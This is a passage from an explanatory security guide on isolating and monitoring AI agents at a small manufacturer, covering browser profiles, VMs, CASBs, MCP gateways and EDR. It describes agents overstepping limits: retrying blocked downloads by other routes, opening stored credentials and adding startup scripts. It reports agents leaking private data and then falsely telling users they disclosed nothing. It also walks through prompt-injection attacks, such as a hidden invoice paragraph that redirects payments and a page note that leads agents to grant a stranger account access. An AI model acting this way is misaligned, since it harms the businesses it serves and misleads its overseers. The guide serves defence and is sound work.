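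The agent's profiles should have few other extensions, because extensions can attack one another. Borah describes a flaw, disclosed in May 2026, that let an extension with no declared permissions send commands to Claude.

A Chrome extension policy that the administrator sets for the whole computer applies to all its profiles, so allowing Claude in Chrome on the clerk's laptop this way also allows it in the payments profile. The administrator can instead set a different policy for the company account signed in to each profile. It may be easier, though, to use another browser for payments, such as Edge, which has its own data directory, and block nearly all extensions there.

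When the thief's invoice arrives, the agent opens it in the browser profile for routine work and reads the pale paragraph telling it to change the account number. The agent's narrow role in the accounting system blocks the change, and the separate profile keeps the agent out of the clerk's own session, where the change would succeed. If the accounting system has no narrow role, the separate profile still keeps the agent out of the bank's site and the clerk's mail, but the agent can change the account number to the thief's.

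The site lists in Claude in Chrome can enforce the same division, but a missing login is a firmer limit than a site permission because no mode setting can give the profile a session cookie it doesn't have. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, in Claude Code's automatic mode the extension skips its own check of a site if the classifier has already approved the action, unless a rule denies that site.

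### Stronger separations

Companies that want agents to run commands need a boundary enforced by the operating system, separate hardware or another provider. These options are roughly in order of strength and cost.

| Separation | What the agent can no longer reach | What it may still reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second account on the same computer | The clerk's private files and browser folders | Shared folders, programs installed for everyone, the network | Set-up, and moving files between accounts |
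| Virtual machine | The clerk's operating system | Folders shared with it, the network | A second system to update |
| Cloud browser or cloud PC | The clerk's computer | Accounts signed in there, any company systems connected to it | A subscription, and trust in the provider |
| Dedicated machine on a restricted network | Everything except the permitted hosts | Those hosts, with whatever logins it has | A computer, and network rules to maintain |

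#### A second operating-system account

Windows and macOS already separate users' files from each other, and the Windows service that protects stored data also separates their encryption keys. So an agent that runs under its own account can't normally open the clerk's browser folders.

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview called agent workspace, in which each agent has its own Windows account and works in a separate session while the employee continues to use the computer. An administrator has to turn the feature on, and it is then on for every user of the computer. The separation is incomplete, because agents can request access to six of the employee's folders, including Documents, Desktop and Downloads. In later preview builds, she can choose for each agent whether Windows always allows this, asks every time or never allows it. If she chose "always", the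 agent could open a bank statement in Downloads. Agents can also open folders that every signed-in user may read, and use programs installed for everyone.

In June, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced Microsoft Execution Containers. A developer states which files and network addresses an agent may use, and Windows enforces the limits. The lightest version, process isolation, restricts a program inside the employee's own session and suits coding agents. Session isolation gives the agent a different account, with a desktop, clipboard and input devices separate from the employee's. Windows attributes the agent's activity to the agent's own identity, which helps investigators distinguish it from the employee's activity.

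*Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that the containers became generally available in October, but that Microsoft was still promising the central policies that would let administrators manage them across a company. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes a learning mode that blocks forbidden operations and lists them in a report. The manufacturer could use it to find out which files an agent needs before setting the rules. The reports cover only process containers on Windows, so they would not help with an agent in a session container.

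#### A virtual machine

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. If an attacker takes over the agent inside it, the company can delete the machine and build a new one.

Microsoft recommended this in February for OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent, meaning one that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw can download new abilities, called skills, which are programs that other people have written. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) says that companies should treat it as untrusted code with lasting credentials and should not run it on an ordinary workstation. A company that still wants to evaluate OpenClaw should:

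- run it in a dedicated virtual machine or on a separate physical device;
- create accounts and tokens only for the agent, with few permissions, and replace them regularly;
- give it only non-sensitive data;
- restrict its outgoing connections to known destinations;
- check its saved instructions for changes, and rebuild the machine regularly.

Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* reaches much the same conclusion and describes the program as a research project that should run only in a disposable sandbox. Both companies sell security products, and neither reports testing the set-up it recommends. Their reasoning is still sound, because a person who installs a malicious skill has installed malware, whatever the model does.

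An attacker may have changed the agent's saved instructions to influence its later runs. An administrator who restores the old saved state during a rebuild may restore those changes too. Microsoft also points out that a backup of OpenClaw's whole folder contains its tokens, while a backup of its workspace alone does not.

By June, OpenClaw could run in Microsoft's containers on Windows. The containers limit which files and networks it can reach, but they don't limit what its credentials allow, so the advice about dedicated accounts still applies. Microsoft also plans micro-VMs, small virtual machines for riskier work, because researchers have found that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. The micro-VMs were still experimental in October.

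Invoices would not count as non-sensitive data under Microsoft's test, because they show prices and account numbers. The manufacturer would do better to use a narrower agent than to treat invoices as non-sensitive.

#### A cloud browser or cloud PC

ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps the agent off the clerk's computer. Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents provides an entire Windows computer in the cloud, which the company's own administrators manage. If an attacker takes over the agent, any damage to the machine is limited to a cloud computer that the company can discard.

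VentureBeat's *How to test OpenClaw without giving an autonomous agent shell access* describes a similar design from Cloudflare, which runs OpenClaw in a micro-VM that disappears when the task ends. The design also keeps encrypted storage that survives restarts, so a planted instruction saved there could remain after the micro-VM is gone.

Customers want cloud PCs to do more, and each added capability weakens the separation. Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) announced a preview that lets agents on cloud PCs open applications on a company's own premises under agent identities, and a private preview of cloud PCs that persist between tasks. The on-premises connection would suit a manufacturer whose accounting system runs on a server in the building, but it gives the agent a route back into the company's network. A persistent machine also keeps any changes an attacker makes to it.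 Microsoft says the staff who process its own sales, from quote to payment, use the service to handle high-volume transactions faster, but the announcement gives no figures.

#### A dedicated machine on a restricted network

A separate computer for the agent shares no files, keys or memory with the clerk's computer. But an agent on the office network can usually still reach file servers, printers and other people's laptops. To limit this, the company can put the agent's computer on its own network segment and set the firewall to allow connections only to the mail system, the accounting system and the suppliers' websites.

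TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* rates the isolation of a separate small computer as only medium, below that of a virtual machine, because it is a real machine with real credentials. Separate hardware is a stronger boundary than a simulated one, but the rating makes sense if it reflects how people use such computers, signing in to everything and leaving them running. A dedicated machine signed in as the clerk can change a supplier's account number as easily as her laptop can.

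This manufacturer may do better to use a spare laptop for payments. The clerk and the finance manager need the bank's website for perhaps half an hour a week. A laptop that opens only that site, with no mail and no agent, would protect the most valuable login without moving the daily work to another machine.

### How separation breaks down

Single sign-on can give a clean browser profile access to many applications after one login. Many companies have employees sign in once to an identity provider, such as Microsoft or Google, which then signs them in to other applications. When the clerk first opens the new profile, every application asks for a login, which stops an agent. Once she signs in to one application through the provider, the others may open without another login. On some company computers, the browser can even sign in automatically with the Windows account.

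A browser profile set up for a shared invoice mailbox in Microsoft 365 is normally signed in as the clerk, because staff open shared mailboxes through their own accounts. The agent needs its own account at the identity provider, with access only to the applications it uses. An administrator can check this access by signing in to the agent's profile and entering the addresses of the payroll system, the file store and the administration pages. The agent can also open any of these that load without another login.

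Staff also move work across levels because it saves time. There are no published counts of how many people keep agents out of their main profile, but software makers have responded to demand for agents that can use it. Google's tool server still uses a separate profile by default, but Google added the option to connect to a live session, which it said many users had requested. OpenClaw's *Multi-profile and existing-session attach* describes two built-in profiles, an isolated one and one called "user" that attaches to the person's signed-in Chrome. OpenClaw calls the second option higher-risk and tells people to choose it only when they are at the computer to approve the connection. JetBrains' *Javascript Debugger* explains how developers whose test browser opens without their usual extensions can keep their preferred browser data in a separate directory. A developer who then signs in to everything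 there has recreated the profile that Chrome's rule protects.

A clean profile can also be less convenient for browsing. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) found that some bot checks accept an established account and browser profile more readily than a new one.

Shared documents can carry planted text from one level to another. Suppose the agent at the public level researches a possible supplier and saves its notes in a shared spreadsheet. A sentence planted on the supplier's website may end up in those notes, which the agent at the internal level then reads while signed in to the accounting system. The same can happen at the payments level if the finance manager asks the accounting system's built-in assistant to review drafts that contain the supplier's wording, so the rule against agents at that level has to cover built-in assistants too.

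*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) shows that a short note on a web page can lead an agent to misuse a user's signed-in session. On a test website, the user asked an agent to summarise a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on the page said that an access review was blocking the work and suggested using the "default positive option". The agent followed the link and approved a stranger's request for access to the account. In another version, the user asked the agent to complete pending set-up tasks, and a note led it to register an outside address to receive the account's billing events. The unauthorised action succeeded in all 73 undefended attack runs, with agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. When harmless text replaced the note, the agents attempted the action in none of 92 runs.

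Telling the model that only the user's task could authorise access helped little, as Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved the request in 7 of 10 runs. Hossen then had the service check each request against what the user's task had named before the agent started. The agents sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs, and the service rejected every one. It accepted the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it. The attack was simple, but the site was artificial and never asked for a password at the approval step, as some real services do, and stronger models may resist better.

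In a profile with no accounts, the link from the test would lead to a login page. In the profile for routine work, the approval would give a stranger access to whatever the agent's account can read. That access would continue after the company deleted the profile or rebuilt the machine, because the service stores the permission, not the browser. The manufacturer can require an administrator's consent before any outside application connects to its mail, and should review those connections whenever it rebuilds an agent's machine.

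Information can also pass from one website to another through the agent's working context, the text the model has read during a session. *AgentTell* (2026) reports on 9,760 sessions with six models, in which agents learned something private on one website and then worked on another. The user had forbidden them to disclose the information, and the task didn't require them to. The agents still revealed it through their actions in 61.1 per cent of sessions, for example by choosing an option that matched the user's affiliation. In 34.5 per cent of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user at the end that it had disclosed nothing.

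Those agents reused one profile throughout a session, but the information passed through the model's context, not through cookies. Two profiles would not prevent this if one agent session used both. An agent that has just read the bracket supplier's prices might enter one as the "target price" on a competitor's public quotation form. The clerk should therefore start a new session for each level and not reopen one from another level.

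The hardest pressure to resist is the pressure to log the agent in, because its usefulness depends largely on that access. An agent at the public level can look up a tax number, but it can't read an invoice. The manufacturer can still ask how much extra work it would take to do without each login. The supplier websites are probably worth a login, because the clerk would otherwise have to open dozens of them. The accounting system may not be worth one. If it has no narrow role for the agent, the agent can put the week's invoices into a spreadsheet with fixed columns for supplier, date, reference and amount, and the clerk can check the file and import it under her own login. The spreadsheet has no column for a bank account, so the agent has nowhere to enter the one in the thief's paragraph.

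## Monitoring cloud traffic with a cloud access security broker

Leaving the bank column out of a spreadsheet protects one kind of record in one system. The invoice agent still reads mail and visits dozens of supplier websites, and other employees may run agents that the manufacturer hasn't found. A cloud access security broker (CASB) is a service that monitors and controls staff use of cloud applications. Companies first bought CASBs to find out which file-sharing sites their employees used and to keep confidential documents off them. Vendors now also sell them as a control on AI agents.

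A CASB can work inline, with traffic passing through it on the way to the application, or it can connect to the application and read its records afterwards. Many products do both. In *Web services*, the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, lists the main parts of Microsoft's product as log analysis that detects cloud applications, connectors to those applications, and a proxy.

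### Inspecting traffic on its way

The clerk's browser encrypts what it sends to the accounting system with Transport Layer Security (TLS), so a machine between the two can normally read the site's name and little else. To read more, the company has to decrypt the traffic at a proxy:

1. The company installs a certificate on the clerk's laptop that makes the laptop trust the proxy, and a client program that sends her traffic there.
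2. When she opens the accounting system, the proxy answers in its place with a certificate it has issued itself, and her browser accepts it.
3. The proxy decrypts each request, records who sent it and where it was going, and compares its address and contents with the company's rules.
4. It either refuses the request or encrypts it again and forwards it. The reply returns the same way.

Microsoft's version is called Global Secure Access. According to Microsoft's *How to configure Global Secure Access web content filtering*, only rules based on site names work without decryption. Microsoft's *Verify Global Secure Access Readiness for AI Workloads* adds that all of the product's AI rules depend on decryption and on traffic reaching the proxy. An administrator who writes the rules before setting up decryption and routing can end up with policies that have no traffic to act on.

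A reverse proxy works from the application's side, so it needs nothing on the laptop and also works on a private one. When the clerk signs in through the company's identity provider, the provider sends her browser to the proxy. In Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps, the address then changes from `myapp.com` to `myapp.com.mcas.ms`. However, the proxy controls browser sessions, so Microsoft advises administrators to block desktop programs that could reach the application without a browser.

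### Reading the application's records afterwards

In connected mode, an administrator authorizes the CASB to use an application's programming interface. The CASB can then collect the activity log, scan stored files and list the outside programs that employees have connected. Practical 365 explains that Microsoft's product shows who opened a given file and when. Connected mode covers activity from any computer, including one that never uses the company's network.

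Connected mode is slower, because each application limits how many requests the CASB may make. Microsoft warns that some policies may run for several hours or days. That may be soon enough to catch a changed account number before Friday's payments, but too late to stop a customer list from leaving the company. Connected mode also needs a connector for each application, which a small accounting package may not have. The connection is a privileged credential, often with access to everybody's files, so it needs an owner and an inventory entry, as any agent does.

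Data loss prevention (DLP) tools look for sensitive data leaving the organisation. They can work inline, checking a file or message before it goes out, or connected, searching files already in the cloud. According to *Configure Custom Headers*, a page on Daily.Entra.News, a site that tracks Microsoft's documentation, basic rules in Microsoft's proxy allow or block content by type, while a scan by Purview, Microsoft's DLP product, examines what the content says. The basic rules can block too much. For example, blocking JSON, the format in which many programs exchange data, can break ordinary websites.

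| Task | Inline | Connected |
|---|---|---|
| Find unapproved AI services | Lists the sites that company computers contact | Lists outside programs with access to company accounts |
| Restrict uploads | Blocks a file before it leaves | Quarantines a stored file afterwards |
| Control OAuth grants | Can block the outside program's website | Lists grants and their permissions, and can revoke them |
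| Flag odd volumes | Counts requests and data per person or computer | Compares files opened or messages read with past activity |

### The invoice agent on four routes

How much a CASB can record about the invoice agent depends on where the agent runs.

| Route | Inline inspection shows | Connected mode shows | Neither shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension in the clerk's browser | Her browser's requests to each site, and the extension's messages to its vendor | Actions under her name in connected applications | Whether she or the agent clicked |
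| Program on her laptop that calls interfaces directly | Its requests, if the client captures them and decryption works | The account or key behind each call | Tools that run entirely on the laptop |
| Agent on the vendor's cloud computers | Her conversation with the agent | The agent's actions in connected applications | Its visits to suppliers' websites |
| One cloud application calling another | At most, the moment she pressed "Allow" | The grant, its permissions and its use | What the outside application does with the data |

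#### An extension in the browser

Claude in Chrome sends traffic to the mailbox, the supplier sites and the accounting system with the clerk's cookies, and this traffic looks like her own work. The extension also sends traffic to Anthropic. Anthropic lists the addresses it uses, including `claude.ai` and `api.anthropic.com`, and says that any controls a company has placed on them still apply. Other Claude products use the same addresses, so blocking those addresses to stop the extension also stops ordinary Claude chats.

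The proxy can make better use of the second stream by adding a header, a labelled line of text, to requests for services that restrict which organisations' accounts may sign in. Microsoft's proxy has been able to do this since September 2026, and Daily.Entra.News lists Claude among those services. Unlike Anthropic's Chrome policy for pinning logins, the header also covers a browser the clerk installed herself, as long as her laptop sends its requests through the proxy.

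#### A program on the laptop

Suppose the agent is Claude Code with a key to the accounting system. Inline inspection works best on this route because the client software on the laptop can identify the program that sent a request. Daily.Entra.News' *How to manage the Internet Access profile* (2026) describes a setting called Agentic Acquire, which captures all web traffic from local agents such as Claude's and GitHub Copilot's command-line tools. A company can use it even if another vendor's proxy handles its employees' browsing. Microsoft's discovery tool then traces the traffic to a user, a device and a process. It labels an agent "shadow" if nobody has registered it in the company's identity system, and Microsoft gives OpenClaw as an example.

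Microsoft's client still doesn't capture traffic that uses IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, or QUIC, a newer way of carrying web traffic. Microsoft advises administrators to make computers prefer IPv4 and to block QUIC at the firewall. Most sites fall back to the older method when QUIC is blocked.

Certificate pinning is harder to deal with, because a program that pins certificates accepts only those it already knows and stops working when a proxy presents another. Administrators usually respond by exempting the program from decryption. In June, Perimeter 81 (2026), a network security service, added a way to exempt a whole application by its identity. If somebody exempts the agent's program this way, the proxy can no longer read the agent's requests to any site.

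#### An agent on the vendor's computers

When the clerk uses ChatGPT's cloud browser, the requests to the accounting system start in OpenAI's data centre and never cross the manufacturer's network. A proxy on her laptop records only what she types to the agent and its replies.

The reverse proxy may close part of this gap, since it works at sign-in and needs nothing installed on the computer. If the accounting system uses the company's identity provider, the cloud browser's session should also pass through the proxy, although a company would have to test this. The company can also refuse sign-ins from computers it doesn't manage, which would keep the cloud browser out. Neither measure covers suppliers' websites or the bank, because their logins don't go through the manufacturer's identity provider.

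Otherwise the company depends on what the vendor exports. For workspace agents, which staff build and share inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) says that Enterprise and Edu customers can send logs of agent runs and tool calls to their data loss prevention (DLP) and security systems. It gives a target of delivering 99 per cent of events in under 30 minutes. A DLP tool that receives an event half an hour after it happens can report a leak but not prevent it.

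Microsoft lets customers route traffic from agents built in Copilot Studio, its agent-building product, through its proxy. Microsoft says these agents have unmonitored and unrestricted outbound access until an administrator turns this on. After that, a single set of rules covers the whole company, and someone has to open and save each existing custom connector before its traffic goes through the proxy. Microsoft's *Configure Global Secure Access, the Secure Web and AI Gateway for agents* lists Outlook as a supported connector, so the company could filter an invoice agent's mail traffic. But Microsoft excludes Computer Use, the tool that lets an agent operate a screen, and an invoice agent would need something like it to use suppliers' websites that have no API.

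#### One cloud application calling another

The clerk might instead connect an outside invoice-reading service to her mailbox. The service can fetch her messages from the mail provider's servers even when her laptop is off. No request passes through a proxy, but connected mode shows who granted the access and what it permits, and an administrator can then revoke it. Tutorials Dojo, a training site, says Microsoft's app governance feature monitors such services' permissions, usage and anomalies.

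Alerts about unusual volumes of activity are most useful here. The service has its own entry in the log and does one job, so its activity should be steady. If it normally reads 15 messages a day and one night reads 40,000, somebody may have broken into it, as happened to the AI tool in the incident Okta described. The CASB would not show what the service, or an attacker inside it, does with the messages after reading them.

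### Harm that looks like ordinary work

Volume alerts work badly when the agent shares the clerk's session. At 300 invoices a month, she opens about 15 on a working day, spread over several hours. An agent might open them all in five minutes, so an alert set to her normal pace would go off every day until somebody raised the threshold. The alert could also miss the thief's attack, which adds only one saved form to those requests, or an export of the customer list, which may be a single download.

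A different weakness of content rules is that they recognise a type of data but not whose it is or why the agent is entering it. For example, an international bank account number (IBAN) contains two check digits. To test an IBAN, software moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number from 10 for A to 35 for Z, and divides the result by 97. A valid IBAN leaves a remainder of 1. A DLP tool can therefore find account numbers with few false alarms, but the thief's number also passes the test because it belongs to a real account. Blocking every IBAN would stop the clerk from doing her job.

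DLP works better on data the task never needs. Invoice work doesn't involve the customer list, so the manufacturer can block outgoing webmail that contains many customer records. The rule works whether the agent or the clerk sends the message, but it can fail if the agent follows planted instructions to rewrite the records in a form the tool doesn't recognise.

Cisco argues that pattern matching also misses attacks written in ordinary sentences, and the thief's paragraph is an example. Cisco sells a product that addresses this problem. Its claim that competing services rely only on older tools doesn't hold for Microsoft, which also offers prompt inspection.

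Each step of the theft is also something the clerk might do. The proxy would record that her browser opened an email, downloaded a PDF, opened a supplier's record, saved it and created a draft invoice. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a draft from an organisation that sets standards for testing security software, says that attacks on agents often look harmless at any single step and malicious only when someone views the steps together.

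A company could write a rule that alerts the finance manager when somebody saves a supplier's bank details within an hour of opening an email from that supplier. The manager could then hold the payment until a colleague has called the supplier. Genuine changes would also trigger the alert, but they are rare enough here for somebody to make those calls. The rule needs records from both the mailbox and the accounting system, so it fails if the accounting system has no connector and its traffic doesn't pass through a proxy that decrypts it.

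### Filtering rules and prompt inspection

Microsoft now lets administrators write rules that apply only to agents. A rule can also specify an HTTP method, which is the type of operation a web request performs. GET retrieves a page, POST submits data, PUT and PATCH change a record, and DELETE removes one. Microsoft's example blocks PUT, PATCH and DELETE to stop agents from writing to company systems.

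That rule would not have stopped the invoice agent. According to Daily.Entra.News' *Configure Web Content Filtering* (2026), Microsoft reduced its traffic categories in July to "agent" and "non-agent", and counts web browsers as non-agent. The clerk's extension sends its requests through Chrome, so the agent rule probably would not apply to them. The example also leaves out POST, which ordinary web forms use to save changes. If the manufacturer blocked POST as well, agents could not create drafts.

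A narrower rule would be more useful. If the accounting system saves bank details through a separate address, rather than sending every change to one address, the manufacturer can block POST requests to that address for everyone except the finance manager. Microsoft's rules can vary by user, so this would add a restriction that the accounting package lacks. It would apply equally to the clerk, the extension and Claude Code, provided their traffic passes through the proxy.

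Prompt inspection examines the messages sent to the AI model. Microsoft's version, Prompt Shield, extracts the prompt from a request to a service such as Claude or ChatGPT and blocks it if it looks like an injection attempt. Microsoft lists several limits that matter for invoices:

- It checks text but not files, so it would miss the paragraph if the agent sent the PDF itself to the model.
- It handles up to 10,000 characters and truncates the rest. At about 3,000 characters a page, a thief might avoid the check by placing the paragraph after four pages of terms and conditions.
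- It works only with services that send prompts as JSON, which excludes Gemini.
- It blocks further requests once it reaches its rate limit. Agents send far more requests than people typing questions, so one might stop halfway through a batch.

### Enterprise browsers

An enterprise browser applies the company's rules inside the browser, where pages are already decrypted. Microsoft Edge does this for people signed in to a work account, so Microsoft's product doesn't have to route their traffic through its reverse proxy. The session rules can stop a person from downloading, copying or printing sensitive documents, or require another sign-in check before a sensitive action. Microsoft's deployment guidance also recommends using data loss prevention (DLP) in Edge to check what staff type into AI services.

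These rules avoid the problems of pinned certificates and uncaptured traffic, and they would make it harder for an agent to download the customer list. But they mostly cover data leaving a page, whereas the thief needs the agent to enter data. A browser could in principle distinguish an extension's clicks from the clerk's, since both happen inside it. A buyer should ask a vendor to demonstrate this ability before paying for it.

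### Gateways that check each action

A gateway for agents checks each tool call, as Dantuluri and Sundi's broker does. Most current products check calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting agents to tool servers. Suppose the accounting vendor offers a tool server. To create a draft, the agent sends a request with the tool's name, such as `create_draft_invoice`, and the supplier, date and amount. A gateway can allow that tool and refuse `update_supplier`, even if the agent's account has the clerk's full role. A web proxy would have to infer which action the agent was requesting from URLs and HTTP methods.

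The first problem is recognising the traffic. Gerstenhaber and Johnson explain in *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it* that an MCP server can have any web address, so searching logs for "mcp" misses some servers. Cloudflare, the network company that published their article, looks for a header containing the protocol version. A request with this header is almost certainly MCP, but older or non-standard programs may omit it. The protocol's July 2026 version also puts the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can apply a rule without reading the message body.

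Gerstenhaber and Johnson compare three places to check a call:

| Place | Advantage | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's program | Covers tools that run on the laptop, before any data leaves | The company must set it up in every agent program its staff use |
| The network | Covers many programs and servers at once | Local tools, and laptops whose traffic bypasses the proxy |
| The tool server | Knows who is calling and exactly what the tool will do | Protects only servers that include the check |

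Cloudflare checks its own servers with WriteGuard, which assigns each tool a risk level. WriteGuard allows reads, records permitted changes as made by an agent, and blocks critical actions before the tool runs. This would be the strongest arrangement for the manufacturer, because switching to another agent program would not avoid the check.

A network gateway is easier to get around. An employee who knows an approved server's address can connect an agent to it directly, so Cloudflare's customers can block MCP traffic that bypasses their own gateway. The tool server should also refuse direct connections. Even then, an agent with the clerk's browser session can open the accounting website and edit the supplier there. A gateway therefore works only if the agent has no other login to the same system.

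Daily.Entra.News' *Configure Global Secure Access MCP firewall to secure Model Context Protocol traffic* (2026) describes a Microsoft preview that can block every server except approved ones, or a single tool on an approved server. The preview doesn't inspect local servers or batches, which pack several calls into one message, so an administrator should test whether a blocked tool still works inside a batch. Netskope, a CASB vendor, can allow, block or raise an alert on MCP traffic, but charges separately for data loss prevention (DLP). MuleSoft's *MCP Global Access Policy* returns an error when an agent calls a blocked tool, but supports only protocol versions up to June 2025. The 2026 revision changed the protocol considerably, so buyers should check which versions a gateway can read.

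Administrators of OpenAI's workspace agents can restrict the values an agent may send with an action, as well as the action itself. If the accounting connection allowed it, the manufacturer could cap the amount of each draft. Actions that change data need human approval by default, but the person who builds the agent can change that.

### Sales claims and independent tests

Microsoft advertises its service as securing access to "any AI or agent from any provider, running on any platform", but the documented coverage is much narrower. Agent discovery covers only Copilot Studio agents and agents on computers with Microsoft's client installed, which leaves out an agent in OpenAI's data centre. Microsoft also promises consistent prompt protection "across all AI apps, agents, and LLMs" (large language models), although Prompt Shield can't read files or Gemini's traffic. Some of the documented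 functions would help the manufacturer, but a buyer should judge the service by its lists of known limitations.

No published independent test appears to measure how well a CASB detects or stops a misled agent. NSS Labs, which tests security products, examines the wider bundles in which vendors sell CASBs, but says its method concentrates on threat prevention, such as blocking malicious sites. It reports testing Zscaler's service in the second quarter of 2026 with 4,873 malware samples, 317 exploits and 583 attempts to evade detection. A good result in that test is little evidence that the service would stop a misled agent, because the thief's invoice contains no malware and exploits no software flaw. NSS Labs has since published a method for testing AI protection products that includes agents' tool calls. AMTSO's guidelines were still at version 0.1 in June.

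AMTSO's draft is already useful to a company that wants to run its own test. The manufacturer could set up a copy of its accounting system with invented suppliers and send the agent an invoice containing the pale paragraph. It should first run the attack with the CASB's blocking turned off, because an attack that fails without blocking can't show whether the product works. AMTSO also advises testers to count the model's own refusals separately from the product's blocks, and to repeat runs because the same model can behave differently each time. The manufacturer should also process a week of ordinary invoices with the same settings, since it would soon turn off a product that stopped the theft by blocking half the invoices.

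## Monitoring the computer with endpoint detection and response

A CASB records what crosses the network or reaches a connected application. It can miss Claude Code searching the clerk's folders for saved passwords, because the search can finish before any data leaves her laptop. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on the computer itself that records running programs and can stop them. Companies adopted it to catch malware and human intruders years before their employees ran agents. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), a memorandum to American federal agencies, describes EDR as combining continuous monitoring and data collection with rules-based analysis and automated response.

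### From process records to alerts

A process is a running program, usually started by another process. Microsoft's *DeviceProcessEvents* lists what its EDR product, Defender for Endpoint, stores each time a process starts. The record includes the new program's file name, a fingerprint of the file, the full command line, the user account, the process that started the program and that process's own parent. Other records cover files and network connections.

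Suppose the clerk uses Claude Code for her invoices instead of the browser extension. The records for one invoice might look like this:

| Time | Process | Started by | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Claude Code | Terminal | Connected to `api.anthropic.com` |
| 09:14:40 | Command shell | Claude Code | Started a Python script |
| 09:14:41 | Python | Command shell | Opened `invoice-2291.pdf` |
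| 09:14:58 | Python | Command shell | Connected to `books.ledger.example` |

An analyst can trace the connection to the accounting system back to the window where the clerk started the agent, but the records don't contain the text of the PDF or show why the agent connected. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes Uber's detection system for agents, makes the same point about EDR in general. EDR records that a program wrote a file, but not the prompt or reasoning that led to it.

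EDR compares the records with behavioural rules, which describe patterns attackers tend to leave. Security products used to rely heavily on fingerprints of known malicious files, but attackers evaded them by changing the files. Behaviour is harder to change, because an intruder who wants saved passwords has to access the place where the computer stores them.

Vendors often sort these rules by the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Credential access means stealing passwords, sessions or keys. Execution means running the attacker's code, and persistence means making sure it survives a restart. Evasion covers attempts to avoid detection, and command and control covers communication with computers the attacker has taken over. Some rules block the action, while silent rules let it continue but record it so that the software can evaluate it together with later events.

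### A week of alerts caused by coding agents

Coding agents do many of the things these rules describe. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* reports which rules the agents triggered on customers' Windows computers during seven days in June 2026. Sophos counted unique machines instead of alerts, so repeated alerts from one laptop didn't dominate the result.

| Type of rule | Largest categories | Share |
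|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Credential access | 56.2% |
| | Execution | 28.8% |
| | Programs with a low reputation, blocked by a stricter protection mode | 4.1% |
| Silent | Evasion | 38.5% |
| | Command and control | 34.0% |
| | Execution | 11.1% |

The largest group of credential alerts, 42.6 per cent, came from a rule against programs that decrypt a browser's saved credentials. In Sophos's example, an add-on asked Windows to decrypt protected browser data so that Claude Code could operate the browser, much as password-stealing malware does. Sophos considers this instance almost certainly harmless but still thinks the rule was right to block it.

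In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from Python's official website using a built-in Windows tool that attackers often use for downloads. Sophos' software blocked it. Codex tried variations for about ten minutes, then switched to a second built-in tool, which the software also blocked. Analysts used to treat this kind of persistence as a sign that a person was at the keyboard, because a simple script stops when its one method fails.

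Other cases were harder to judge. While running in a mode that skips its permission prompts, Claude Code closed a user's browser, ran a script that opened the browser's stored credentials and listed the logins saved in Windows. Cursor, another coding agent, tried to put a script in the Windows startup folder. The file's name suggested an ordinary application, but Sophos couldn't confirm what the script was for.

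The study covers one vendor's customers for one week, and Sophos calls it a "first-pass, short signal dump". The study doesn't report machine totals or how many computers ran agents without triggering a rule, so readers can't calculate how often agents cause alerts.

The percentages suggest that the numbers were small. The shares for the four credential rules were 42.6, 36.2, 12.8 and 8.5 per cent, exactly what 20, 17, 6 and 4 machines out of 47 would give. The three shares published for blocking alerts match 41, 21 and 3 out of 73. Larger totals could produce the same figures, but percentages based on thousands of machines would rarely fit such small whole numbers. The blocking figures therefore probably describe a few dozen machines. They are useful evidence of what agents do but weak evidence of how common each behaviour is.

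Sophos also reviewed the cases its analysts had investigated for customers in the year to 29 June 2026. According to *Fake AI, real malware*, 86 cases were tagged as involving AI. Of these, 34 were genuine attacks, 25 were harmless developer tools that had triggered behavioural rules, and 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. Most of the attacks used fake copies of AI software. Sophos found no confirmed case in which an agent carried out an attack with minimal human involvement. In two cases a malicious software package ran on a customer's computer, and Sophos couldn't tell whether a person or an agent had installed it.

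### How agent alerts hide real ones

Harmless alerts cost time to investigate, and they also make each remaining alert less convincing. Suppose a security team protects several thousand computers and one of its rules detects 1.8 real intrusions a week, with five false alarms. The share of alerts that are real is:

1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 5) ≈ 26%

Staff then begin using coding agents, which trigger the same rule 100 times a week while doing harmless work:

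1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 5 + 100) ≈ 1.7%

The rule detects as many intrusions as before, but only one alert in 59 is now real. At ten minutes per alert, the weekly work rises from just over an hour to nearly 18 hours. A more sensitive rule would barely help, because even if it detected both intrusions in a week with two, only 1.9 per cent of alerts would be real. Cutting agent alerts from 100 a week to ten would help much more, raising that share to 11 per cent.

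In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson explained this effect with the example of a small network that has 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught both intrusions and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, about a third of its alarms would be false. At one false alarm per 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. Nobody had tested how security staff respond to so many false alarms, so Axelsson relied on studies of people who monitor power stations and factories. He concluded that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false.

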